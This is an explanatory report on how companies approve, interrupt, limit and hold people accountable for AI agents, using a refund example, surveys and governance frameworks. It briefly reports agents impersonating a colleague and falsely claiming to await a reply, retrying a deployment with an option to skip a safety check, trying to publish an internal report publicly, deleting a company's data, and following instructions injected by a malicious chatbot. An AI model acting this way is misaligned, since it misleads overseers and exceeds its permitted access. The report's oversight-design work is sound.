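# Human approval, interruption and accountability for AI agents in companies

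## What agents do at work and where people come in

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and using tools, such as running code, searching a database or calling another company's payment service. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it, an agent can act on its own output. Companies now let agents change their software, write to their customers, issue refunds and alter systems while people are working on them. There is no agreed definition of an agent, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes agents as usually able to plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

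An agent's mistake can reach a customer or a bank account before anyone has looked at it. A company that uses agents must therefore decide who approves their actions, who can stop them, who checks the finished work, and who explains and pays when something goes wrong. Because of how agents work, different people often hold these jobs.

### The working cycle

These agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. The model cannot issue a refund itself. According to *How tool use works*, technical documentation from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, the model never runs anything. It outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, then other software runs the operation and the result goes back into the conversation. The software around the model that receives its tool calls and carries out, holds or refuses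 them is the runtime. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a harness and defines an agent as a model plus its harness.

In an invented example, a customer writes to a retailer that her kettle arrived broken and that she wants her £45 back, and a support clerk hands the complaint to an agent. The runtime sends the model the complaint, the retailer's instructions and a list of the tools it may call. The model outputs a call to the order-lookup tool with the customer's order number. Looking up an order changes nothing, so the runtime runs the lookup at once and returns the result, which shows that the order cost £45, was paid for by card and was delivered on Tuesday. The model then outputs a call to the refund tool with the card account and the amount. The retailer has set its runtime to hold any refund above £30, so the call waits for a supervisor,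 who reviews and approves it. The runtime passes the refund to the payment company and receives a confirmation. The model then makes a third call, which sends the customer a message, and reports to the clerk that the case is closed.

Each tool call has a fixed form. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists its parts as the tool's name, the input values, and an identifier that later matches the result to the request. The supervisor needs to see the input values because "a refund" could be for any amount and go to any card.

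Whether a company can stop a tool call before it runs also depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes tools that run in the customer's own application from tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. The refund call passes through the retailer's software, which can hold it. A web search call arrives in the same response as its results, so the retailer's software has no chance to stop it.

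Since every result feeds the next step, an early error carries into later ones. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The harm came from the combination of steps, none of which looks like a familiar model error on its own. The same researchers used a Claude model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, and it placed the original error at a median of 18% of the way through the run. Because the sample included only failures, the figure doesn't measure how often agents go wrong. But a person who looks only at the end of a long run will probably often be looking long after the mistake.

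### Who has a part in the outcome

Behind the refund stand five parties, any of which may have contributed to a bad result.

| Party | What it contributes | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The laboratory whose model produced the refund call |
| Agent product vendor | Builds the model into a working product, usually with a runtime and standard instructions | The software firm that sells the support agent |
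| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in its own business and decides what it may do there | The retailer |
| User | Gives the agent its task | The support clerk |
| Tool or infrastructure provider | Runs the services that the agent calls, or the machines on which it runs | The payment company and the cloud host |

The customer is none of the five, although she is the one who goes without her money if the refund goes astray.

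One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent built on them. A retailer that builds its own support agent is both vendor and deployer.

Texts use these terms differently. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, follows the Act in defining the deployer as whoever used the system "under its authority", and adds an upstream provider, the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the deployer is the organisation that adapts a model to a particular use, which in the example would be the software firm as much as the retailer. A retailer that reads "the deployer is responsible"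 in a contract or policy paper should check which company the writer means.

Knowledge, like the work, is spread across different actors. A model developer cannot fully foresee risks that arise only when its model is connected to particular tools in a particular business, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, though the developer is better placed than anyone downstream to stop the model from reproducing sensitive training data. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, but they adapt the system to the setting where harm occurs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that no single actor fully understands how the whole system works.

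Opinions differ on who should then be responsible. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators point to the deployer rather than the model vendor, while practitioners answer that a deployer may struggle to oversee every agent and decision. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the coordinating software, the "wrapper" around the model, the duty to protect the user from harm and resolve any problems with third parties. It gives the end user final responsibility for the decision to use the chain of services. That division is hard to apply inside a company, because the end user may be an employee who was told to use the agent, and because software cannot be held accountable, so the wrapper's duty must pass to the firm that built it or the firm that runs it. IMDA is also concerned that accountability becomes diffuse when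 many actors are involved, and asks organisations to set out in advance who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and with outside vendors.

### Approval, interruption, acceptance, accountability and liability

Suppose the refund went to the wrong card. The lookup returned two orders under similar names, and the model took the card account from the wrong order.

The supervisor gave *approval*, which means she decided before the action ran that it could run. She saw an amount and a card number, and both looked ordinary. Later that afternoon, an on-call engineer noticed that the agent had sent three refunds to one card, so he paused the agent. This was an *interruption*, which means stopping or redirecting an agent while it is working. The engineer needed the power to stop the agent and a reason to use it, but he didn't have to judge whether any of the refunds was correct.

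His pause does not bring the money back. Wang and colleagues point out that restoring an agent's own state does not undo its effects on outside systems. In their simulated company, the renamed account kept its false name after the run ended. A company can sometimes do a rollback, which returns a system to its state before the agent acted. Otherwise it needs a compensating action, which here means paying the right customer and asking the wrong one to return the money.

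In the evening, someone in the finance department reviews the day's closed cases and signs them off. This is *acceptance*, which means deciding that finished work is good enough to use and agreeing to answer for it. Unlike the supervisor, this person can see the whole case, with the complaint, order, payment and message together. They may catch the error, or it may go unnoticed again.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences, within the organisation or before the public. In a well-run retailer it lies with the agent's owner, the named person who answers for what the agent is allowed to do and for its results. If the owner is the head of customer service, she must defend her decisions to let the agent issue refunds and to set the limit at £30, even though she approved nothing that day and may have been on holiday. *Liability* is a legal duty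 to pay for or repair harm. It usually falls on the retailer as a company, which may have to compensate the customer and may then try to recover the money from the vendor or the payment company.

Five jobs fell to four people and a company. In a firm of three, one person might do everything except bear the liability. Companies get into trouble when they treat one job as a substitute for another, most often by assuming that the supervisor's click made her accountable. Software can take over some of the jobs. An automated reviewer (a model or classifier that allows or blocks actions in a person's place) could have decided on the £45, but it could not have explained the decision to the customer or borne any consequence.

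Agents are also designed for different amounts of human attention while they run. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user, in order of rising autonomy for the agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA draws on this paper for a scale of four levels. At the lowest level, a person reviews every action, so the supervisor would see even the order lookup. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and a person can pause it or take over its work at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at failures or critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, which is roughly the retailer's arrangement. At the highest, the agent needs no approval, and people at most audit what it did.

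### How often a person is involved

Two studies give some idea of how companies use these arrangements. The larger is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Half of it concerns the company's public API, through which other firms' software calls the Claude models. Anthropic classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

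These figures are reassuring but less certain than they look. Claude made the classifications, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Where the researchers could check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Claude can also miss people, because a customer's own software may send the result to a human reviewer whom Anthropic cannot see. "Involved in some way" is a loose test, since a person who typed the opening request may count. An agent with restricted permissions also counts as safeguarded even if nobody ever looks at its work. None of the three percentages measures the share of actions that a person approved before they ran.

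The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample, and a single bad one can do serious damage, as the software company PocketOS found when an agent deleted its data. The percentage also depends on what the agents were doing. Anthropic counted tool calls rather than tasks or companies, so an agent that edits the same file fifty times counts fifty times as much as one that makes a single payment. Software engineering made up almost half of the traffic, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. The retailer's agent made three calls, and two of them, the payment and the message, would be hard to take back. On the other hand, some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests with no real victim. The sample also covers only one provider's customers.

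The sample is better suited to comparisons than to totals. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, where the agent has the most to decide. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that the harder tasks may come from experienced users, who in Claude Code approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often.

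*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with and a survey of people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and gathered 306 survey responses, keeping the 86 about systems in production or in a pilot. They found that 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

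Every survey question was optional, and these figures are based on few answers. Sixty respondents answered the question about steps, and 47% of them chose the lowest option, four or fewer. The question asked how many steps could run before "user input" was required, which covers more than approval. For example, a clerk who tells the agent which of two orders the customer meant has given input without approving anything. The 74% figure for human checking comes from 31 answers to a question that let respondents tick every method that gave them confidence in the quality of the output. On the same question, 52% ticked model-based checks and 42% ticked rule-based checks. The answers show that most of these teams used human checking, but the claim that they relied mainly on it is the researchers' interpretation.

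The interviews partly support that reading. Every interviewed team that used a model to judge outputs also had people review them. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance, and six gave their agents read-only access. In one case an agent diagnoses failures in running systems and proposes a plan, and engineers carry it out. The agent has no tool for making the changes itself, so a person has to act even without an approval button. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, mostly among teams in the Americas, and they warn against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

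A newer figure is available only second-hand, from *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which cites a 2026 survey by Dynatrace, a seller of monitoring software. According to the survey, people in large enterprises verify 69% of agents' decisions, and about half of agent projects are still in trials. The 69% is a share of decisions, while Anthropic's 73% is a share of tool calls and the 74% of Pan and colleagues is a share of systems, so the three can't be combined into one estimate of how much of agents' work people check, and their closeness is probably chance.

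Few of those who write guidance expect people to keep checking every action. IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible as chains of actions lengthen. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and that companies require fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. Developers would build the mechanisms that make an agent pause for a person, and deployers would choose the form of oversight that suits their business. At the retailer, somebody has to decide that refunds above £30 will wait for approval, and be ready to change the figure when it proves wrong.

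## Naming an owner and limiting what the agent may do

Before an agent starts work, the company has to appoint the person who sets its refund limit, the people who approve its larger payments and the people who can revoke its access. A company that delays these choices will probably have to make them during an incident, when the one employee who understood the agent may have left.

KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) warns that companies may be adding agents faster than they decide who owns the results. In KPMG's survey for the first quarter of 2026, 54% of organisations were deploying agents, up from 12% in 2024, and 63% required a person to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% a year earlier. KPMG advises leaders to write down who owns the outcomes before they widen an agent's scope. KPMG sells advice on the subject, and its figures don't show who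 validates the outputs or whether that person has the authority to reject them.

### The people to name

IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divided the work for a system of agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner confirms that the system serves a proper business need and answers for its responsible use. A risk team advises on access rights, an in-house AI team builds and maintains the system, and specialists check the drafts before using them. Under this arrangement, the owner doesn't have to be an engineer or read every draft.

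Microsoft makes a similar division in Entra Agent ID, its service for registering agents and controlling their access. Microsoft calls the technical administrator the agent's "owner" and the person who answers for the agent's purpose its "sponsor". A head of customer service who answers for a refund agent would be its sponsor in Entra, and the engineer who manages its credentials would be its owner.

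Entra requires at least one sponsor when somebody creates an agent identity, while a technical owner is optional. If an employee creates the agent through an application and names no sponsor, the software makes that employee the sponsor, even if that employee has no authority over refunds. A sponsor can disable the agent's identity and change its sponsors, but cannot change its settings. Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on who can re-enable a disabled agent. One passage says only technical owners can, and another says sponsors can too. A company that relies on this restriction should test before launch whether a sponsor can re-enable an agent.

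Approvers need enough knowledge to judge what they see, and IMDA asks organisations to make sure they have it. It gives the example of people who generate code with an agent but lack the engineering skill to review it. A team leader who approves refunds has to know the returns policy and be able to open the order. She also needs to be free to refuse. If her bonus depends on how many cases she closes, or if she must ask a manager before turning a request down, her approval means little. IMDA recommends that the system deny an action by default when no approver can be reached.

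Someone with the software permissions to revoke the agent's access must also be available whenever the agent is running. If a refund agent runs overnight, for example, that means having someone on call until morning.

Finally, the owner needs a successor. Microsoft tells companies to make sure someone takes over when a sponsor moves or leaves. It also allows a group to be the sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. In May, Microsoft (2026) limited new group sponsors to Microsoft 365 groups and groups with dynamic membership, whose members the software selects using staff records such as department. A group keeps the role filled when one person leaves, but each member may assume that another is paying attention. A company that uses a group should still name one member as the owner, and a deputy.

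### Borrowed credentials or a separate identity

An agent uses credentials, such as a password or an access token, to get into a payment system or a customer database. The system checks these credentials before it carries out a request. The agent can use an employee's credentials or have its own.

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* reports that agents in large companies usually run with the access of the employee who created them. The paper draws on interviews with ten practitioners and a survey of 370 executives, conducted by two researchers at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, described how this can defeat access rules. If an employee who is allowed to see patients' health records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can get the records by asking the agent. An attacker who takes over such an agent gains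 access to everything its creator can reach.

| What the company needs to do | The agent uses an employee's credentials | The agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The agent can reach whatever the employee can, unless each tool restricts it | The company can grant order lookups and refunds and nothing else |
| Revoke | Closing the account locks out the employee too | The company can disable the agent while its staff keep working |
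| Trace | The log shows the employee's name for the agent's actions | The log shows the agent's name, but the company must also record whom it acted for |
| Replace a leaver | The agent may fail when the account closes, or keep its access if nobody closes it | The agent keeps its identity and gets a new owner |

When an agent uses an employee's credentials, the easiest problem to underestimate is tracing who did what. If the log shows that a clerk's account issued forty refunds at three in the morning, the company can't tell from it whether the clerk or the agent issued them. NIST, the US federal agency for technical standards, points out that users who share credentials with an agent let it impersonate them. NIST was writing about consumer services, but the same problem arises inside a company.

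An agent with its own identity can act independently or on behalf of a particular employee, and IMDA wants the company to record which it is doing each time. It also recommends that permissions cover only what the task needs, expire after a set time or session, and never pass from one agent to another. A user should not be able to give an agent more access than the user has.

None of this fully prevents the leak in the health example. If the company gives the agent access to patients' records and lets all staff use it, a clerk without clearance can still get them through the agent. The system must also check the access rights of the person asking. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, hired a consultancy to test for this. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked indirect questions, such as asking about a hotel's revenue as a property employee, then compared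 the answers with those authorised users received.

Identity systems were built for people, and some problems with using them for agents remain unsolved. IMDA acknowledges that most of these systems assign fixed permissions in advance and struggle when one agent serves several people with different rights or creates other agents to help it. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to a NIST request for information, Cloudflare, Ericsson, the identity company Okta and others called for unique credentials for each agent, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed. Okta would gain from selling products that provide these controls, but IMDA, which does not sell such products, also recommends unique identities and narrow permissions.

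### Limits in the software and instructions in the prompt

A retailer can state in the agent's prompt, the instructions given to the model before it starts, that it must never refund more than $2,000. The retailer can also make the refund tool reject any larger amount. The two methods usually produce the same results.

The instruction and the refund tool's limit differ when the model makes a mistake or somebody tries to mislead it. The model processes the instruction as text, together with the customer's complaint and everything else in the conversation. The instruction makes a call for a $5,000 refund less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a message claiming that a manager has already agreed to the payment may make the call more likely. The refund tool only compares the amount in the call with $2,000, and a persuasive message doesn't change that comparison.

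Outside text can redirect an agent. IMDA reports a trial by Google and several Singapore government agencies in which testers had a browser-operating agent interact with a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes followed these instructions and went to arbitrary web addresses. IMDA does not say how often this happened, so the trial shows only that it is possible. One remedy it mentions is a list of permitted websites, which would block visits to any other site regardless of what the model had read.

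IMDA prefers fixed rules that the system enforces, especially for riskier actions, because someone may bypass an instruction in a prompt, the model may stop following it, and different users may word it differently. For risks that are hard to express as a rule, such as harmful content, IMDA thinks a safeguard that uses a model can work better. In the Credo AI survey, 80.2% of executives rated safeguards that block agents from breaking company policy as critical or highly critical. 40% rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but that figure leaves out those who answered "critical", so the two figures don't show that executives prefer software to people.

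Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, tightly limits what its payroll agent may do. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that names the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses, and a maximum total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential, and blocks and logs any that it doesn't allow. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent never receives them and nobody can trick it into revealing them. IMDA's framework, which describes the system, gives no test results, but the method doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

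A limit prevents only the kind of error it measures. If each refund is limited to $2,000, an agent can still send $45 to the wrong customer, and can do so fifty times. A limit on one tool also fails if the agent can do the same thing another way. An agent that can use a web browser might issue the refund on the payment company's website, so it is safest to set the limit on the payment account itself.

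A refund agent's permissions are easier to list than those of an agent that investigates faults in unfamiliar software. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company can give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, but they leave the question open.

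### What Singapore and NIST ask of deployers

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version of Singapore's framework in January 2026. IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

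IMDA asks a company's leaders to define what agents may be used for and which data they may reach. One central system should issue and track every agent's identity and permissions, so that the company can find its agents and remove those it no longer needs. Contracts with vendors should cover security, performance and data protection, and the company should ask the vendor for a separate identity token for each agent and for logs of its tool calls. If the vendor can't provide them, IMDA suggests using another supplier, building the agent in-house or giving it a narrower task. Before launch, the company should attempt forbidden actions to confirm that the controls stop them, then decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

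NIST has set no comparable expectations. In their February paper, Booth and colleagues propose a project on identity for agents inside companies, excluding agents from untrusted outside sources. They want to find out how to use existing standards to distinguish agents from people, link an agent to the employee for whom it acts, and tie each action to the person who authorised it. They plan to produce a practice guide with worked examples that use commercial products.

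*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses to the paper. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments but has no finished guide, and NIST is inviting more comments on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where NIST used to write "AI".) NIST also proposes covering single-agent and multi-agent systems in a set of security controls. An American retailer can use Booth and colleagues' questions as a checklist, but it cannot yet claim to follow a NIST standard for agent identity.

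### One owner and many agents

Practitioners doubt that naming owners will be enough. Some companies in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* had thousands of agents, many of them built by employees without technical training. Overseeing them all is hard, and the interviewees feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear owner to shut them down. If a company lists one manager as the owner of 300 agents, it can hold that manager responsible, but there may be no one who knows what the agents do.

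An owner doesn't have to watch every action, as long as she makes sure that a person or a system checks the agent's work. But she must know which agents she has. Almost all the practitioners in the study wanted an inventory of agents, their owners and where they run, and one said, "You have to start with a catalog". They also wanted a card for each agent that names its owner, its tools and other connections, and the evidence that it has no more access than it needs. The researchers recommend generating the cards automatically from the agent platforms, since a card filled in once by hand will soon be out of date.

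Companies can also manage similar agents together. In Microsoft Entra, a company creates agent identities from a shared definition, called a blueprint. Administrators can see all the identities made from a blueprint and revoke the blueprint's permissions. According to Semperis, a security software company, disabling a blueprint disables every agent identity made from it. An owner of 300 identical refund agents could then set one policy for all of them and stop them all at once. However, a mistake in the blueprint would also affect all 300, and disabling the blueprint to stop one faulty agent would stop the 299 that work properly.

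Companies can also review more autonomous agents more closely. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels by how much they can do without a person. IMDA reports that agents at the lowest levels get a light review, while those at higher levels may need a review of their technical design and testing. By default, MSD also confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system.

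These replies work best when the agents are simple or are copies of one another. They are less convincing when one person owns dozens of different agents that call one another, because she may not be able to predict how changing one will affect the rest. Practitioners asked for maps of these connections, which would show her the problem but not give her more time to deal with it. It is unknown how many agents one person can own well, so a company should probably refuse to launch another agent if its proposed owner cannot explain what her existing ones are allowed to do.

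### An authority record for a refund agent

A deployer can put these decisions in a short authority record. The example below uses an invented American retailer and invented amounts. A real company would have to weigh the cost of each review against the losses it prevents.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Refund orders in the retailer's own system to the original payment method |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
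| Successor | Deputy head of customer service, from the day the owner leaves or changes job |
| Access | Own identity; can read orders and call the refund tool; cannot see full card numbers |
| Up to $200 per order | The agent refunds alone |
| Above $200 and up to $2,000 per order | A team leader approves first |
| Above $2,000 per order | The refund tool refuses, and an employee takes the case |
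| Any batch run | The finance manager approves first, whatever the amounts |
| Daily ceiling | $10,000 for all refunds outside batch runs |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027 |
| Who can stop it | The owner, her deputy, any team leader on shift, the on-call engineer |
| Who can restart it | The owner and the on-call engineer together |
| Who can change this record | The owner, with the finance manager's agreement |

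Dayos, a Singapore automation company described in IMDA's framework, uses three similar bands for its IT support agent. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The refund tool enforces the refund limits, and the agent has no permission to change them. The prompt repeats the limits so that the agent doesn't promise a customer a $3,000 refund that the tool will reject. The tool accepts an order number and an amount, and it looks up the payment method itself. The agent therefore can't choose which card receives the money, although it can still pick the wrong order.

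The amounts apply to the total refunded on each order because the agent could otherwise split a large refund into smaller ones. Suppose it tries to return $600 in three calls of $200. The first call goes through, but the second would bring the total refunded to $400, so it needs a team leader's approval. If no team leader answers by the next day, the tool cancels the call and passes the case to an employee.

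Batch runs need their own rule because many small payments can add up to a large total. If the retailer recalls a kettle and owes 400 customers $45 each, every refund is below $200, but together they come to $18,000. The finance manager approves a list with a fixed number of refunds and a fixed total, much as Terminal 3 does for its payroll, and the tool pays only the refunds on the list. The $2,000 limit still applies to each order.

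The daily ceiling protects against errors that can't be spotted in a single payment. On a normal day the agent makes about 100 refunds averaging $60, or $6,000 in all. If a fault made it refund $200 on a different order every minute, it would pay out $96,000 in eight hours. The ceiling stops it after 50 refunds, which takes less than an hour. But on the busiest day after Christmas, the ceiling may also hold up customers with good claims until the owner and the finance manager agree to raise it.

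The agent's credentials expire on the same date as the record. To renew them, the owner must confirm that the retailer still needs the agent and that everyone named in the record still has the role it assigns them. If the owner leaves in January and both her post and her deputy's are vacant, the agent loses its access on 31 March even if everyone has forgotten about it.

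## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Under the retailer's authority record, any refund above $200 goes to a team leader. A dollar limit works well for refunds, but the same agent may also write to customers or change their order records, and those actions have no dollar amount. The company needs a way to sort everything the agent can do, so that people can focus on the actions that could cause real harm.

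### Sorting actions by their consequences

Whether an action needs a person's approval depends mainly on whether the company can undo it and at what cost, how much the company could lose if the action is wrong, how many people the error would affect, and whether it would reach anyone outside the company. The last factor matters because a company can tell its own staff to correct an error but can only ask outsiders to do so. For example, a customer who receives another customer's address may not delete it when asked.

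No single answer is enough to decide whether an action needs a person's approval. An email can't be unsent, but if it thanks the wrong customer for her patience, the retailer will at most have to apologize. A delivery address is easy to change back until the parcel leaves the warehouse. The classes below are invented examples that take all four answers into account.

| Class | What it would take to put an error right | Examples at the retailer | Treatment |
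|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Nothing, or a quick correction that no outsider notices | Looking up an order; drafting a reply | The agent acts alone |
| Limited | A small payment or an apology to one customer | Refunding $45; telling a customer that her parcel is late | The agent acts alone, and staff check a sample later |
| Serious | A large sum, or keeping a promise made to an outsider | Refunding $900; offering compensation in writing | A person approves first |
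| Critical | More than the company can put right, or repairs for many people at once | Refunding 400 orders in a batch; deleting customer records | A senior person approves first, or the runtime refuses |

A scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) combines these considerations into one number, which Anthropic used to grade past sessions of its coding agent. A score of 0 means a fully reversible change in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A score of 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database, and 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A single number makes sessions easy to compare, but it isn't enough for choosing an approver. A 5 could mean that an action is hard to undo or that it affects many people, and different employees may be the right judges of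 each.

A company needs to classify individual calls as well as tools, because one tool can make calls of every class. The command `git push`, for example, uploads code to a shared store, which is routine if the store is the team's private one but may leak the company's code if it is public. Anthropic's automated reviewer therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. Another command, `git reset --hard`, discards changes that the programmer has not yet saved to the project's history, so the reviewer first receives a list of any such changes. In an incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Small changes to a command can matter just as much. In a case described in an engineering article by Anthropic, an agent's deployment command failed a safety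 check, and the agent tried again with an option to skip the check.

The refund tool has the same problem. A $45 refund is a limited action the first time, but a second $45 refund on the same order is probably an error, and a fiftieth refund to the same card in one afternoon is probably fraud or a fault. To tell these cases apart, the runtime has to check the order's history and keep running totals, as well as read the amount.

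Companies lose these distinctions when they exempt a tool from approval by name. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

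### An expected-cost rule

The classes identify the actions that could hurt the company. They don't show whether a review is worth what it costs. The following rule, which is only an illustration, compares the two. Ask for approval when:

*chance of harm × loss × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of the review*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents. The loss from an action depends on how many people it affects and whether the company can undo it. If the company can, the loss is only the cost of undoing it.

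Suppose a team leader who costs the retailer $40 an hour spends three minutes on each review, so a review costs $2. One refund in 100 goes wrong and loses $500, an average loss of $5 per refund. A perfect reviewer would prevent all of that loss. One batch run in 1,000 goes wrong and loses $50,000, an average loss of $50 per run.

| Action | Catch rate | Average saving | Worth a $2 review? |
|---|---|---|---|
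| Single refund | 100% | $5.00 | Yes |
| Single refund | 13.6% | $0.68 | No |
| Batch run | 5% | $2.50 | Barely |
| Batch run | 13.6% | $6.80 | Yes |
| Batch run | 89% | $44.50 | Yes |

The catch rates below 100% come from a coding study by Anthropic. In that study, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% late in long sessions, while an automated reviewer caught 89%. These rates are used here only to show the method and may be quite wrong for refunds.

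Dividing the cost of a review by the average loss gives the lowest catch rate at which the review pays for itself. That rate is 40% for the single refund and 4% for the batch, so a distracted reviewer may be worth paying for on batches but not on single refunds.

The same calculation can be used to test the retailer's $200 limit. If one refund in 100 loses its whole amount, reviewing $200 refunds breaks even only if the reviewer catches every bad one. At a catch rate of 13.6%, review breaks even only when refunds reach about $1,470. The retailer could raise the limit or try to raise the catch rate, for instance by showing team leaders the order and the complaint beside the amount.

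Better reviews usually cost more, but for batches they are worth the extra money. A reviewer can't read a list of 400 refunds in three minutes. If a half-hour review costs $20 and catches 89% of bad batches, it saves $24.50 per batch on average, after its own cost. The three-minute review, which costs $2 and catches 13.6%, saves $4.80.

Reviewers also refuse actions that were fine. A wrongly refused refund means a second round of work and an annoyed customer, so the right side of the rule needs another term:

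*cost of the review + chance that the action is harmless × chance that the reviewer refuses it anyway × cost of that refusal*

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the bad single refunds. She saves $2.50 per review on average and costs $2. But if she also refuses three in 100 good refunds, at a cost of $30 each, this adds about $0.89 per review. The total cost rises to $2.89, which is more than she saves. For batches, suppose the finance manager refuses one good run in 100, at a cost of $200 in delay and rework. This adds about $2 per review, which is enough to make the review lose money at a 5% catch rate but not at 13.6%.

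The chance of harm is the least reliable number in the rule. The retailer can estimate it for single refunds by counting how many it had to correct. But thirty batch runs are too few to estimate the chance of an error that happens once in 1,000 runs. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the review at 13.6% saves $0.68 instead of $6.80. A sensible check is to try the rule with a chance ten times higher and ten times lower, and to trust the answer only if it stays the same.

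An average can also mislead a company that could not survive the worst case. The rule treats a one in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $50, but a small shop might pay far more than $50 to avoid that risk. The loss also has to include what customers lose. A retailer that counts only its own money will review too little, because it will leave out losses such as that of a customer whose refund went to a stranger.

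### Actions, plans, exceptions and finished work

A person can approve or reject each action, a whole plan before the work starts, or only the actions that a rule or an automated reviewer flags. They can also review the work afterwards.

| What the person reviews | What she can see | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | The exact tool, amount and target | A few costly actions | Attention falls as requests multiply |
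| The plan | The goal and the intended steps | Tasks that an agent could easily misunderstand | Exact values and surprises come later |
| Exceptions only | The actions picked out for her | Many routine actions with a few dangerous ones | She never sees what the selection misses |
| Finished actions | What the agent did and its effects | Errors that are cheap to correct | She can't prevent anything |

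Most products combine several controls. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems on the market as of April 2026. Fifteen let users approve actions while the agent ran, 16 let them set boundaries in advance, such as which folders the agent could open, and 14 let them write rules for its behaviour. The researchers ranked these controls by their own judgement, not by measurement. They consider approval of each action the most protective but also the most burdensome for users. They see boundaries as a middle course that weakens over time, because users keep clicking "always allow" and rarely take a permission back.

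Wang, Li and Tian also found no product that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. In August, Anthropic moved closer to relying on a model alone by making an automated reviewer the default in Claude Code for individual and team customers. In this form of approval by exception, Claude Code reads and searches files without review because doing so changes nothing, the automated reviewer checks most other actions, and the person may hear only about those it blocks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

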